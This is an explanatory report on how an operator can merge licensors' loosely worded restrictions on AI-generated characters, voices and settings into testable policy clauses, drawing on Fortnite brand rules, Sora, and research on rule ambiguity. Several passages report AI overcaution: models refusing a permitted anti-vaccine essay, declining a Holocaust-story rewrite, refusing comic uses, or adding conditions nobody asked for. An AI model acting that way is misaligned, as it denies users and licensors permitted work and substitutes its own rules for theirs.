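# Combining many rights-holders' informal restrictions into one policy for an AI model

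## What licensors ask of an AI model

An AI model that generates pictures, speech, music or stories can draw on material that belongs to other people, like a cartoon character, an actor's voice, a song or a fictional house. The company that deploys the model (the operator) usually needs the owners' permission, and the owners usually attach conditions in ordinary language, such as "family friendly" or "nothing political". When there are many owners, the operator has to turn their conditions into a single set of rules for the model (the combined policy).

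A rights-holder is anyone who owns a work, character, voice, likeness or trademark. A licensor is a rights-holder who gives the operator permission on conditions, and a restriction is any condition the licensor sets on the model's outputs. A restriction can be a prohibition ("no swearing") or an obligation ("credit the singer"). The operator rewrites each restriction so a machine can use it, as a clause with a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the output it governs) and an effect (what it forbids, permits or requires). Researchers have published little on this task as a whole, and the evidence on its parts comes mostly from other settings, such as video games, copyright enforcement and advertising.

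### Who sets the conditions, and why they are loose

Film studios are the most visible licensors, but estates, performers, music companies, publishers and private people also set conditions, and a single character can involve several of them. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite that players could talk to, using AI to generate his replies and reproduce the voice of the late James Earl Jones. Disney said at the launch that Epic had consulted Jones's family, Disney and Disney's subsidiary Lucasfilm. That same day a player swore at Vader and Vader swore back in Jones's voice, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. On 19 May SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents American screen and voice actors, filed a labour charge against an Epic subsidiary. Its complaint, as summarised in Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes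 Back*, was that the company had brought in AI voices without notifying the union or bargaining with it, and did not concern what Vader said.

A licence gives permission to use something without transferring ownership. Fortnite lets its users build and publish their own games, called islands, some of which use Star Wars material. Disney's licence for that material, which Epic Games publishes, is "limited, revocable, non-transferable, and non-exclusive". This means Disney can withdraw the permission, creators cannot pass it on, and Disney can license the same characters to anyone else. In return, Disney collects 20% of an island's earnings from player engagement and 30% of its earnings from in-game sales.

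Permission can also expire. GamesBeat's *Fortnite’s official Star Wars experiences feature expanded voice lines* explains that licensed music has long made Fortnite creators wary because the owners may approve a track only for a limited time and withdraw it at any moment. Disney's terms for Star Wars music provide for this. Once the music expires, an island that already contains it may stay up, but its creator can't publish updates until the music is removed.

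Licensors write their conditions loosely, probably in part because no studio can list in advance everything a stranger might do with its characters. A loose phrase covers unforeseen cases and lets the owner decide after seeing the result. People also settle details by talking. Kasper Weber, whose company Beyond Creative builds Fortnite games, told GamesBeat that the team picked specific lines from the films and asked Lucasfilm and Disney for them. A model cannot call the licensor while answering a user, so somebody has to settle such details beforehand and write them down.

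### The brand rules in Fortnite

Contracts between studios and AI companies are mostly private, so licensors' actual wording is hard to find. However, Epic publishes rules for each outside brand that Fortnite creators may use. The rules for Disney's Star Wars, the LEGO Group's bricks and Netflix's series *Squid Game* cover much the same topics in different words. These rules bind human creators and were not written as instructions to a model, but they are used here as public examples of how licensors word their restrictions.

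| | Star Wars | LEGO | Squid Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and religion | No preaching; no statements on social, political or religious causes; no real-world political or military symbols | No preaching | No support for "sensitive topics" and no statements about them |
| Highest age rating, North America | Teen (Fortnite's general limit) | Everyone 10+ | Teen |
| Highest age rating, Europe and UK | PEGI 12 (Fortnite's general limit) | PEGI 7 | 12 |
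| Changing the material | Some freedom with scenery; characters, vehicles and weapons exactly as supplied | No change of shape; colours from presets only | Only with the tools in Epic's editor |
| General conduct | Nothing that could "harm or offend others" | "Keep things fun" | No separate rule |

All three sets contain a rule against advertising, preaching and campaigning, and its near-identical heading suggests a common template, but the restrictions differ. In the versions Epic Games publishes, the LEGO Group tells creators not to "preach about sensitive topics, like political parties or religion", while Netflix more broadly prohibits using its characters or assets "to support, align with, or make statements regarding any sensitive topics". The LEGO wording seems to allow a neutral quiz about how elections work, but under Netflix's wording, a Squid Game guard who reads out the questions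 is arguably making statements about a sensitive topic. Disney repeats the LEGO sentence word for word and also prohibits religious imagery, uniforms or flags that copy those of real political or military groups, and statements on issues such as war or gun use.

The rules also differ in scope. LEGO's ban on preaching applies to anything in the island. Netflix's applies to the use of Squid Game characters and assets, so a campaign poster on a far wall with no Squid Game material near it might be allowed. Both companies offer politics and religion only as examples of sensitive topics, so readers may disagree about whether vaccination, policing or climate change also count.

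Age limits are the most precise restrictions in the three sets because they rely on an outside rating system. Before publishing, each creator fills in a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a system that game-rating authorities run jointly, and receives a rating for each region. Epic Games' *IARC Overview and FAQs in Fortnite Creative* caps all of Fortnite at Teen in North America and PEGI 12 in Europe. The LEGO Group wants a lower limit in most regions, but its limit matches Fortnite's in South Korea and Russia. The Squid Game limits match Fortnite's general ones everywhere except Brazil, where the limit is 12 instead of 16. They appear in Epic Games' *Working with Squid Game Islands in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* but not in the brand rules, so an operator who collected only the documents entitled "brand rules" would miss the difference in Brazil.

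Star Wars has no table of its own. In *Working with Star Wars Islands in Fortnite*, Epic Games asks for an "age-appropriate rating", refers creators to the general system, and advises them to build "with all audiences in mind". Nearly identical advice accompanies the LEGO limit of Everyone 10+ and the Squid Game limit of Teen, even though the Squid Game toolkit includes a device that lets players vote to eliminate each other. A reader could not infer either limit from the advice alone.

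The companies are stricter and more concrete about modification. LEGO creators may not stretch or crop a brick, or recolour it beyond the preset colours, and whatever they build must look as if it were made from real bricks. Netflix allows changes only through Epic's editor. Disney lets creators scale, rotate and overlap scenery and recombine it into new structures, but what it calls hero assets (characters, vehicles and weapons) must stay exactly as supplied. Creators may change the length, volume and looping of Star Wars music, but may not remix it, alter its speed or pitch, or mix it with other songs or sound effects.

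These rules don't work well for a generative model. A Fortnite creator places a finished Stormtrooper that Disney supplied, and anyone can compare the result with the original. An image model draws a new Stormtrooper each time. Read literally, the demand to use only genuine assets would forbid every picture the model makes. A licensor who wants generated pictures therefore needs a different rule, perhaps one that states how far and in which respects a drawing may depart from the character.

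Disney's instruction for Star Wars assets has the loosest wording. It says not to use them in a way that could "harm or offend others", or in an "obscene, violent, or discriminatory manner". The same toolkit offers creators blasters, lightsabers, gun turrets and an Imperial Air Strike that damages every player in the target area, so "violent" evidently doesn't have its dictionary meaning here. A person who has played Fortnite would understand that cartoon combat is allowed but cruelty is not. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026), which apply to every island, clarify this in part by banning realistic violence and realistic blood. They allow "scary" content as long as it is not "intense or sustained", but those words also need interpretation. A model that had only the Star Wars sentence would have to guess, and might refuse to draw a lightsaber duel or let something nasty through.

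Disney also requires the description of every Star Wars island to include a fixed disclaimer that the material is neither official nor endorsed by Disney. An island must contain at least one Star Wars asset to count as a Star Wars island. The Developer Rules require creators to give credit wherever a content licence requires it. All three brands forbid creators to mix their material with other companies' brands, even with those companies' consent.

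Epic and the licensor enforce the rules together. Disney, the LEGO Group or Netflix can report an island, Epic removes it and withholds its earnings, and repeat offenders lose access to the brand's templates or to their accounts. This arrangement depends on the creator being a person who has something to lose and can learn from a warning. It began to fit less well in April 2026, when Epic introduced a feature that lets creators build AI characters for their islands. The Developer Rules now cover the personas and prompts that creators write for these characters. The creators remain responsible, but a model generates the words that players hear.

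### Restrictions on AI models themselves

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in autumn 2025, let individuals set restrictions on a model directly. Users could put their own likeness into the app and let others make videos with it. In October 2025 Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced that users could limit how their likeness was used by writing text instructions. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* quotes two of his examples, "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary" and "don't let me say this word". Enforcing the first requires a judgment about what counts as political, while the second needs little more than a search of the transcript. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* reported that users could also set style guidelines for their digital double, so the feature covered requirements as well as bans.

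OpenAI at first expected copyright holders to opt out if they did not want their characters in Sora. After a week of videos that included a Nazi SpongeBob, it switched to an opt-in policy and promised copyright holders more control over how the app would generate their characters.

The estate of Martin Luther King Jr. objected to "disrespectful" videos of King, and no more detailed standard became public. On 16 October 2025, the estate and OpenAI announced that OpenAI was pausing the use of King's likeness because of these videos (*Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, 2025). In a joint statement quoted in *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025), they acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should have the final say. A complete pause avoids the need to define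 "disrespectful", but it also blocks respectful videos.

According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), by March 2026 people could supplement the basic protections with stricter guardrails that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of "embarrassing situations". OpenAI had written this restriction once for everybody, but the wording was hardly more precise than what users might have typed.

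The largest licence for Sora came from Disney. In December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement under which Sora could generate short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney described them as "animated, masked and creature characters" and excluded all likenesses and voices of performers. Darth Vader's helmet, for example, belongs to the studio and shows no actor's face, but his voice involves the actor who supplied it. The announcement was vague about conduct. OpenAI committed to "age-appropriate policies and other reasonable controls", and both companies affirmed that they would respect content owners and people's control over their own voice and likeness. No detailed terms have become public. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that on 24 March 2026, a little over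 three months after the announcement, OpenAI said that it would discontinue Sora and that the partnership was winding down.

Hollywood's agreement with ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is even less specific. In February 2026 the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major American studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over its video model Seedance and its image model Seedream. On 17 August the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding that covers both models in services including TikTok, the editing app CapCut and the image and video app Dreamina, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). Neither side has said what the safeguards are. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* points out that outsiders therefore cannot assess them, and that ByteDance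 could quietly loosen them. The pact is not a licence, and the studios have given ByteDance no permission to use their work.

Disney has since found other partners. On 9 November 2026 Adobe and Disney announced a multi-year deal to build private models trained on Disney's characters, settings and art styles, for use by its theme-park design arm, its film studio and the sports network ESPN. Adobe promises "commercially safe" results, according to Constantin's *Adobe becomes Disney's AI partner to build models on its characters* (2026). In August Disney had also agreed to let TikTok's creators make videos with its Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters, starting with a pilot programme, according to CBS News' *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*. Disney material is available to Fortnite creators, TikTok creators and Adobe's engineers under separate agreements,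 so an operator cannot assume that the conditions for a character under one agreement hold under another. These deals are part of a broader market. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), updated in October 2026, is a running list of AI licences and partnerships across the creative industries.

### Where a policy can act

An operator can apply restrictions in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Fortnite creators already define AI characters this way, describing in plain words how a character thinks and what it knows, while Epic adds safety layers on top, according to Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026). Such layers can include a policy classifier, a separate model used to check whether an input or output breaks a given policy. OpenAI ran checks of this general kind on Sora, screening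 the user's prompt and then multiple frames of the finished video and a transcript of its sound. Giving a language model the written policy to apply directly is called policy-as-prompt, and operators can use it for both the generating model and the classifier. Operators can also apply restrictions through training, which shapes what the model tends to produce. The Adobe deal works partly this way, using Disney's own material as training data. Permissions can lapse quickly, as the end of the Sora licence showed, and an operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes but needs more work to undo trained behaviour.

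### An invented example

Suppose an operator runs a model that makes short animated scenes with sound, and the operator has three licensors. A cartoon studio has licensed its characters, including a fox. The studio wants nothing frightening and no other brand named. A singer's estate has licensed the singer's voice and asks for "respectful" use and a spoken credit. A horror-game publisher has licensed its haunted house, on condition that the house is always frightening. A user asks for the studio's fox to sing in the singer's voice inside the haunted house.

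Most of these conditions resemble ones in the real cases. Disney also keeps other companies' brands out of Star Wars islands. The "respectful" condition turns the King Estate's complaint into a rule, and the spoken credit is like Disney's compulsory disclaimer, except that the model has to say it aloud. The publisher's demand for constant fright has no close match, though LEGO's "keep things fun" is also an instruction about mood.

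Each condition is reasonable for the property it protects, but the three licensors set them without considering one another, and the conditions are hard to satisfy together. The house has to be frightening, while the studio wants nothing frightening, which might apply to the whole scene or only to the fox. The estate's credit must name the singer, whose name may itself be a brand. The estate supplied only the word "respectful", which doesn't settle whether it would accept a singing fox. Refusing the request outright would be safe if the conditions really are incompatible. But if some version of the scene satisfies all three licensors, the refusal is an over-refusal, meaning that it blocks an output that every applicable restriction allows.

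## Turning vague wording into testable clauses

In the invented example, the singer's estate asked for "respectful" use of the voice. Nobody can check a scene against that word until someone decides what it covers. The operator needs clauses that two people, or two models, would apply to the same scene with the same result. How to write them depends on what is wrong with the original wording.

### Three faults of wording

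*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) separates vagueness from ambiguity. A vague word has one meaning without a sharp boundary. For example, there is no exact height at which a person becomes "tall". An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm.

The studio's "nothing frightening" is vague because many scenes fall between a dim corridor, which hardly counts, and a screaming corpse, which plainly does. The estate's "respectful" is ambiguous. It could mean that the lyrics must not demean the singer, or that the performance must stay faithful to how the singer sang. A lewd song in a flawless imitation would break the first condition and meet the second. Wording often has both faults. Even after the estate settles on "must not demean", that phrase is still vague.

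A restriction can also omit something a reader needs to apply it. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "do not give medical advice", which has no stated trigger. A lunch-ordering chatbot has to guess whether this rule applies to a diabetic's question about a sandwich. The estate's demand for a spoken credit has the same fault, because it leaves unclear whether a clip in which the voice only hums needs one. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on unclear retail policies, calls this fault a missing condition and also uses the term for omitted exceptions, deadlines and responsibilities. Its tasks each contain about three types of ambiguity, so an operator should expect to find several faults in one short sentence.

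The licensor has to repair each fault differently, by choosing one meaning for an ambiguous word, deciding which borderline cases a vague word covers, and adding anything left out. Some experimental evidence supports matching the repair to the fault. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Chen and Zhang, who found that extra context helped when individual readers were unsure and discussion helped when readers disagreed with each other. Giving every item the same treatment tended to reduce one problem but worsen the other.

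An operator can look for these faults before any model runs. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited the policies of a benchmark in which AI agents work as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. The audit checked whether each clause covers the situation, handles edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on anything unstated. It found 17 gaps from the text alone, 15 of them in the airline's policy. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such a gap, and three models reached the benchmark's official answer in 37% of their attempts at those tasks, compared with 51% for the rest. GPT-5 was the strongest of the three on the clear tasks, but its score fell the most on the unclear ones, which suggests that the unclear tasks were not simply harder.

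The two gaps in the shop's policy did no damage because its software blocked the disputed actions regardless of how an agent read the policy. An operator can sometimes do the same. For example, if ordinary software adds the spoken credit to every clip that contains the singer's voice, the model doesn't have to interpret the credit requirement.

### From a sentence to a clause

The first step is to split the text into individual restrictions. "Nothing frightening and no other brand named" contains two, which may apply at different times and need different checks. Each restriction should be kept with the words it came from. COPAL, Liu and colleagues' system for testing chatbots against company policies, keeps the source passage with every clause and rejects any obligation that the passage doesn't support. This guards against a model adding sensible-sounding conditions that no licensor asked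 for.

Next, the operator fills in the trigger, the scope and the effect. A trigger can depend on what the user wants, earlier events in the conversation, or the kind of thing the request involves. Liu and colleagues use six types of effect. The examples here are invented.

| Effect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PERMIT | Allow the content | The fox may sing |
| PROHIBIT | Forbid the content | The fox may not name another brand |
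| REQUIRE-GATE | Hold the content until a condition is met | New lyrics need the estate's approval first |
| DISCLOSE | Give out certain information | Tell users who owns the fox if they ask |
| WITHHOLD | Keep certain information back | Don't reveal the plot of an unreleased film |
| ROUTE | Hand the request to another person or process | Scenes about the singer's death go to the estate |

The six types came from company chatbot policies, and only 1.1% of the 14,309 clauses in the development set fell outside them. The share would probably be larger for licences for creative material. Liu and colleagues set aside rules about style and treat compulsory disclaimers as special cases, yet licensors ask for both. The horror publisher's demand that its house always be frightening fits none of the six types. An operator who borrows the scheme should add a plain REQUIRE type for things an output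 must contain.

People should check the filled-in clauses, because two language models that reviewed 120 of COPAL's clauses for faithfulness to the source text agreed with each other on only 80.8% of them. The format should therefore be readable by a licensor's lawyer. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) present such a format from IBM in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*. It lists in plain phrases what a reply cannot contain and what it may. They found that discussions between lawyers and engineers easily produce policies too abstract to act on, and that free prose allows interpretations that nobody can reliably enforce or test. Their format has no list of what a reply must contain, although it can call for a disclaimer.

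Filling in the form fixes omissions but does little to fix vagueness. "When the fox appears, PROHIBIT frightening content" completes every field but is no easier to apply than the original. To clarify the clause, the operator needs borderline cases, meaning specific scenes that sensible readers might judge differently. Dong and colleagues generate such cases by showing a language model two versions of a policy and asking for situations that comply with one and break the other. An operator could write a strict and a lenient reading of "frightening" and collect scenes the same way.

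Dong and colleagues also measure how far readers disagree. Each reader answers two questions about a case, whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it, and the two answers together give a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A reader who thinks the policy does neither scores 0.5. If x is the average score over all readers, the disagreement on that case is

4x(1 − x).

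The result is 1 when ten readers split evenly, 0.36 when nine of them agree, and 0 when all ten agree. It is also 1 when all ten score 0.5, because a text that leaves everybody unsure is as unclear as one that divides them. Averaging over the cases gives a score for the whole policy, which can be compared only with the scores of other policies judged by the same readers on the same cases.

Simulated readers can do part of this work. Dong and colleagues compared them with people on 20 campus speech policies, each judged by 30 Americans, and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.48 between the simulated and human scores. That result covers only one subject. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. On a second set, designed to include policies that sound decisive but divide readers, the direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order.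 An operator who wants to know whether "nothing frightening" is clear should therefore ask several readers to judge scenes against it, rather than ask a model how clear the phrase is.

The licensor then rules on each case and gives a reason. Without a reason, a "no" to a scene with a ghost doesn't settle whether the next scene, with a skeleton, is allowed. It also helps to agree in advance who may rule for the licensor, since a brand manager and a lawyer at the same studio may well disagree, and what happens if no answer comes.

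Finally, the operator stores each ruling as a precedent, with its date and the version of the clause it interprets. Courts similarly follow their own earlier decisions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice as one way the law narrows the range of acceptable readings. IBM's format also records versions, and Baracaldo and colleagues report that auditors required this when IBM sought certification for its model development. The stored rulings also make it possible to notice later if readings have shifted.

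Precedents cause trouble when they pile up and nobody revises the clause. The airline policy that Cao audited forbids changes to the cheapest tickets but lets their holders upgrade to a better cabin, and it does not cover upgrading first and then changing the flight. The maintainers of the benchmark's next version repaired the affected tasks one at a time, allowing this in one task and refusing it in another, and left the policy unchanged. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence would have settled both tasks and any later ones. The operator should therefore compare each new ruling with the old ones and, if the reason for it is general, add that reason to the clause.

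### Two conversions in full

The studio's "nothing frightening" has no trigger, so the operator proposes "whenever a studio character is seen or heard". Without a trigger, the rule would also apply to scenes that contain none of the studio's property. The scope is harder to define. A narrow reading covers only how the fox looks and behaves, and a wide reading covers everything in the clip while the fox is present. This choice matters more to the haunted-house request than the definition of "frightening", because the narrow reading allows a cheerful fox in a terrifying house and so doesn't conflict with the publisher's condition. Suppose the studio chooses the wide reading because small children watch clips to see the fox.

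The effect is PROHIBIT, so only the vague word still needs defining. The operator asks whom the scene must not frighten, and the studio says children of about five. The operator then sends six storyboards. The studio accepts a fox walking down a dark corridor, a friendly ghost that joins in the song, and a slamming door that makes the fox jump and then laugh. It rejects a ghost that lunges at the camera with a shriek, and a clip that ends while something unseen is still chasing the fox, because it says a child would go to bed worried. The studio's staff disagree about the sixth storyboard, in which the fox tells a ghost story while the picture shows only a campfire. They eventually allow it if the story ends happily.

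The finished clause might read: "While a studio character is seen or heard, the clip must not combine a sudden loud noise with a threatening image, leave a character in danger at the end, or show blood or a corpse. Darkness, friendly ghosts and a scare that ends in laughter are allowed." The storyboards didn't cover blood or corpses, so the studio has to confirm that ban separately. A reviewer or a model can check most of the clause against the frames and the soundtrack. Deciding whether an image is "threatening" still takes judgment, but they can now compare a new image with earlier rulings.

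Before "respectful" can be tested, someone has to decide what it means. The estate says it cares mainly about the singer's dignity and to some extent about the songs, and that it doesn't mind comedy. Its rulings on sample clips show that the word covered several restrictions with different effects. The estate accepts a cartoon fox singing one of the ballads without parodying it, and a silly new song about soup. It rejects swearing and a line in which the voice recommends a car. For a parody of the singer's best-known ballad or a scene at the singer's deathbed, it answers "ask us".

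| Trigger | Scope | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The singer's voice is heard | The character who has the voice | PERMIT animated and comic characters |
| The singer's voice is heard | The words spoken or sung | PROHIBIT obscenity, mockery of the singer, and endorsements of products, parties or causes |
| The voice sings a song the singer recorded | Any change to the lyrics | REQUIRE-GATE: the estate approves the new words first |
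| The scene refers to the singer's death, illness or family | The whole scene | ROUTE to the estate |

The PERMIT row settles whether a singing fox is acceptable, which the estate's original wording left open. Without that row, a cautious model might refuse every comic use, much as OpenAI, on a larger scale, paused all videos of Martin Luther King Jr. The table is still incomplete because no list will cover everything a user might do with a famous voice. The estate may want a final clause that refers to it any other use it could reasonably find disrespectful. That clause is as vague as the original wording, but it applies to fewer cases, and it has the model ask the estate about them instead of guessing.

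### What research on rules for models adds

A study by He and colleagues examined how much a verdict depends on how the rule is interpreted. They took 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, such as one requiring respect for everyone's privacy, and asked five openly available judge models (language models that score whether an output complied) to apply them to real conversations between people and a chatbot. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about universal equality and another about acting solely for humanity's benefit, at least one judge dissented in over 85%.

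He and colleagues then tried two remedies from the law. One drew on the principles judges in court use to read statutes, such as keeping to the literal words or following the law's purpose. They turned 12 of these principles into prompts and tested them on the five most disputed rules over 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was usually highest, or close to it, when the judge models received no instruction on how to read the rule. But the instructions that helped varied by rule, and for some rules only a few did. Without instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly. An operator could therefore state in the combined policy how to read each clause, for example that its list of banned content is complete.

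The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model proposed new wordings, another judged them under all 12 reading principles, and the procedure kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. It measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all readings lead to the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. A rule to "respect everyone's privacy" and other listed rights became a rule not to "infringe upon" them, and average entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096. A rule to "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule not to "promote or condone" it, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

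These two edits replace a positive duty with a prohibition, as would changing "be respectful" to "do not demean". This change makes a rule easier to satisfy. A reply that never mentions torture passes the new rule but arguably fails the old one. Yet most of the seven people who compared the selected rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that their procedure improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that the result is what the rule's maker intended. A licensor should therefore approve every rewrite, including those that seem only to tidy the wording.

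In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to find unclear rules. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile aims, such as doing exactly what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from four companies answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each aim, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of these scores. In more than 70,000 cases, most of the models diverged substantially.

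Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models pointed to faults in a text by comparing the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. All five models broke the specification in 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues traced such failures to principles that contradict one another or permit several readings.

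The three models that checked compliance also disagreed. Over 5,000 answers, one flagged 48.1% as problematic and the other two about 36% each. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One dispute resembles the estate's problem. A user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in youth slang and emojis, and the model declined on the grounds that the story deserved respect. One checker approved the refusal, while another cited users' freedom to transform material they own, and the specification supported both readings.

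This method suits an operator because it requires few resources. The operator runs the draft clauses through several models, collects the scenes on which they disagree, and sends those to the licensor as borderline cases. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) similarly treats disagreement as a sign that a written set of principles leaves something open, not as proof that any particular reader is wrong. Dong and colleagues cite its finding that different ways of applying the same principles gave the same answer only 73% of the time.

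Agreement among models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay against vaccines, although the specification seemed to allow it. Models with similar training may agree with each other but not with the licensor, so the operator should also send the licensor a sample of the scenes on which every model agreed. None of these studies used licensed characters or voices, and the models in the two 2025 studies are now old, so the methods are more likely to apply here than the percentages.

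### Formal vocabularies

Another approach is to have rights-holders choose from a fixed list of terms instead of writing prose. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a format that website owners use to tell AI companies' software what it may do with their content. RSL Collective's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines six kinds of use, including AI training, input to an AI system, and search. A website owner can permit or prohibit each one, limit permission to certain users (such as schools) or countries, and set a price. The order of the terms doesn't matter, and a prohibition overrides a permission of the same scope.

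This method is attractive because two programs reading the same file should reach the same result. No one has to contact the publisher, and it works for millions of sites at once. In written evidence to the UK Parliament (AIC0023), the RSL Collective argued that terms of this kind can support paid licensing, whereas a blanket opt-out only blocks use.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a smaller vocabulary. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has two categories, training and search, and a rights-holder can allow or disallow each. If the rights-holder states no preference for a category, it counts as "unknown". The draft warns that its contents don't yet reflect consensus in the working group, and it leaves open whether anyone has to obey a preference. Meanwhile,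 IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, has issued guidance for publishers on reserving their rights with existing tools.

Both vocabularies describe what a machine does with a work, but neither has a term for qualities of the output, such as "respectful". RSL can express that an AI system may use the estate's recordings as input in certain countries for a fee, but not that the resulting song must not mock the singer. Outside groups can add terms to RSL, but a new "respectful" label would not help, because programs that didn't recognise it would ignore it and the rest would still need a definition. ODRL, an older and more general rights language, can also express duties such as giving credit, but adjectives pose the same problem there.

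Fixed terms work when they name something easy to observe. Keller and Thomson say their categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes", and the same standard helps sort a licensor's conditions. Territory, expiry date, fee and permission to train can go into a formal vocabulary. Conditions on content, such as the studio's and most of the estate's, need written clauses with rulings attached.

Courts in Hamburg have considered whether ordinary prose can serve as a machine-readable term. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiles datasets for training image models, for downloading one of his pictures from a stock-photo agency's website in 2021. The agency's terms of use, written in plain English, prohibited automated collection. German copyright law allows copying for text and data mining unless the owner opts out, and for works online the opt-out has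 to be machine-readable.

In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim under a separate exception for scientific research. It added, without deciding the point, that an opt-out in natural language could well count as machine-readable, given what AI can now interpret. In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court also found for LAION, but it held that the agency's prose was not machine-readable by the technology of 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

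The case concerns copying works to build a training dataset, not what a model may produce. An operator who has signed a licence is bound by its words whether or not a machine can read them. But if readability depends on the technology of the time, the same sentence could fail as an opt-out in 2021 and succeed a few years later. Even if a machine can read both, "respectful use only" is much harder to apply than the agency's ban on automated collection.

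### How much discretion a licensor should keep

A licensor may prefer to keep the word "respectful" because it can cover uses nobody foresaw. He et al. and Dong et al. both accept such flexibility as a legitimate reason for unclear rules. A detailed list also has a weakness, since users can look for uses that fall just outside it.

Dong and colleagues found no sign that vague terms make agreement easier by letting each side read its own hopes into them. In four online consultations about transport and climate policy, the statements they measured as more ambiguous won no more support across opposing groups than clearer ones. In a separate experiment with small discussion groups, more ambiguous statements drew less strong agreement and hardly changed the amount of disagreement. This is weak evidence about studios with lawyers, because the participants were members of the public discussing politics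 and simulated readers produced the ambiguity scores. A powerful licensor may still gain from vagueness, because it can decide later that the operator broke the deal.

Vague wording gives a licensor less control over a generative model than it seems to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how a language model tends to settle on one meaning for an open-ended term, without the discussion or chance of appeal that people would normally have. It may then apply that meaning to a great many requests. An estate that leaves "respectful" undefined in effect lets the model's developer decide first what the word means, and learns of that decision when a clip becomes public.

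An estate that wants to decide doubtful cases itself can use a ROUTE clause, which sends those cases to the estate before publication. This review takes staff and time. It can work for a video if the user is willing to wait a day, but not for a live conversation like the one with Fortnite's Darth Vader, which needs replies within seconds. Live uses need a default answer for unclear cases, and the licensor should choose it, knowing that a strict default will block some harmless replies.

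The licensor can also change its mind, provided that a new ruling applies only to outputs made after the operator has received it. It gives up the right to treat an output as a breach under a reading it had never communicated. That seems reasonable, because the operator cannot build a reading into the policy before hearing of it. If the estate won't rule on any cases, the operator has to guess or keep the voice out of every scene that somebody might dislike.

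## Finding which restrictions apply to an output

Most of a licensor's clauses apply only when its property appears in the output. For example, the studio's ban on frightening scenes applies only to clips that contain the fox. The operator's system therefore has to establish that a scene contains property from both the studio and the horror publisher before anyone can settle a conflict between them.

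Mistakes at this step affect every later one. If the system misses the singer's voice, it never checks the estate's clauses, and the clip goes out without the spoken credit. If it mistakes an ordinary fox for the studio's fox, it may refuse a horror scene in which the studio has no say. Nguy (2026), in *Which Rules Matter Now?*, argues for separating this step from judging compliance. One action can fall under several sets of rules, and a system that finds one set can still miss another.

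### From a request to a list of clauses

The operator needs a rights register, a table that lists each piece of licensed property with its owner, the limits of the licence and the clauses that come with it. For the invented example, it might begin like this:

| Property | Licensor | Limits of the licence | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox | Cartoon studio | Worldwide, to December 2028 | Nothing frightening; no other brand named |
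| The singer's voice | Singer's estate | Europe, to June 2027 | Spoken credit; limits on words and lyrics; some scenes go to the estate |
| The haunted house | Horror-game publisher | Worldwide, users aged 16 and over | Always frightening |

The system first checks the request for names, nicknames and descriptions, and checks any picture or recording the user has uploaded, so the operator knows early which clauses the model has to follow. The system then checks the finished output, because a model can add things nobody asked for, such as a soft-drink logo on a background wall. The second check has to identify each item and when it appears. The studio's clause applies "while a studio character is seen or heard", so the system needs to find the seconds of the clip in which the fox is present.

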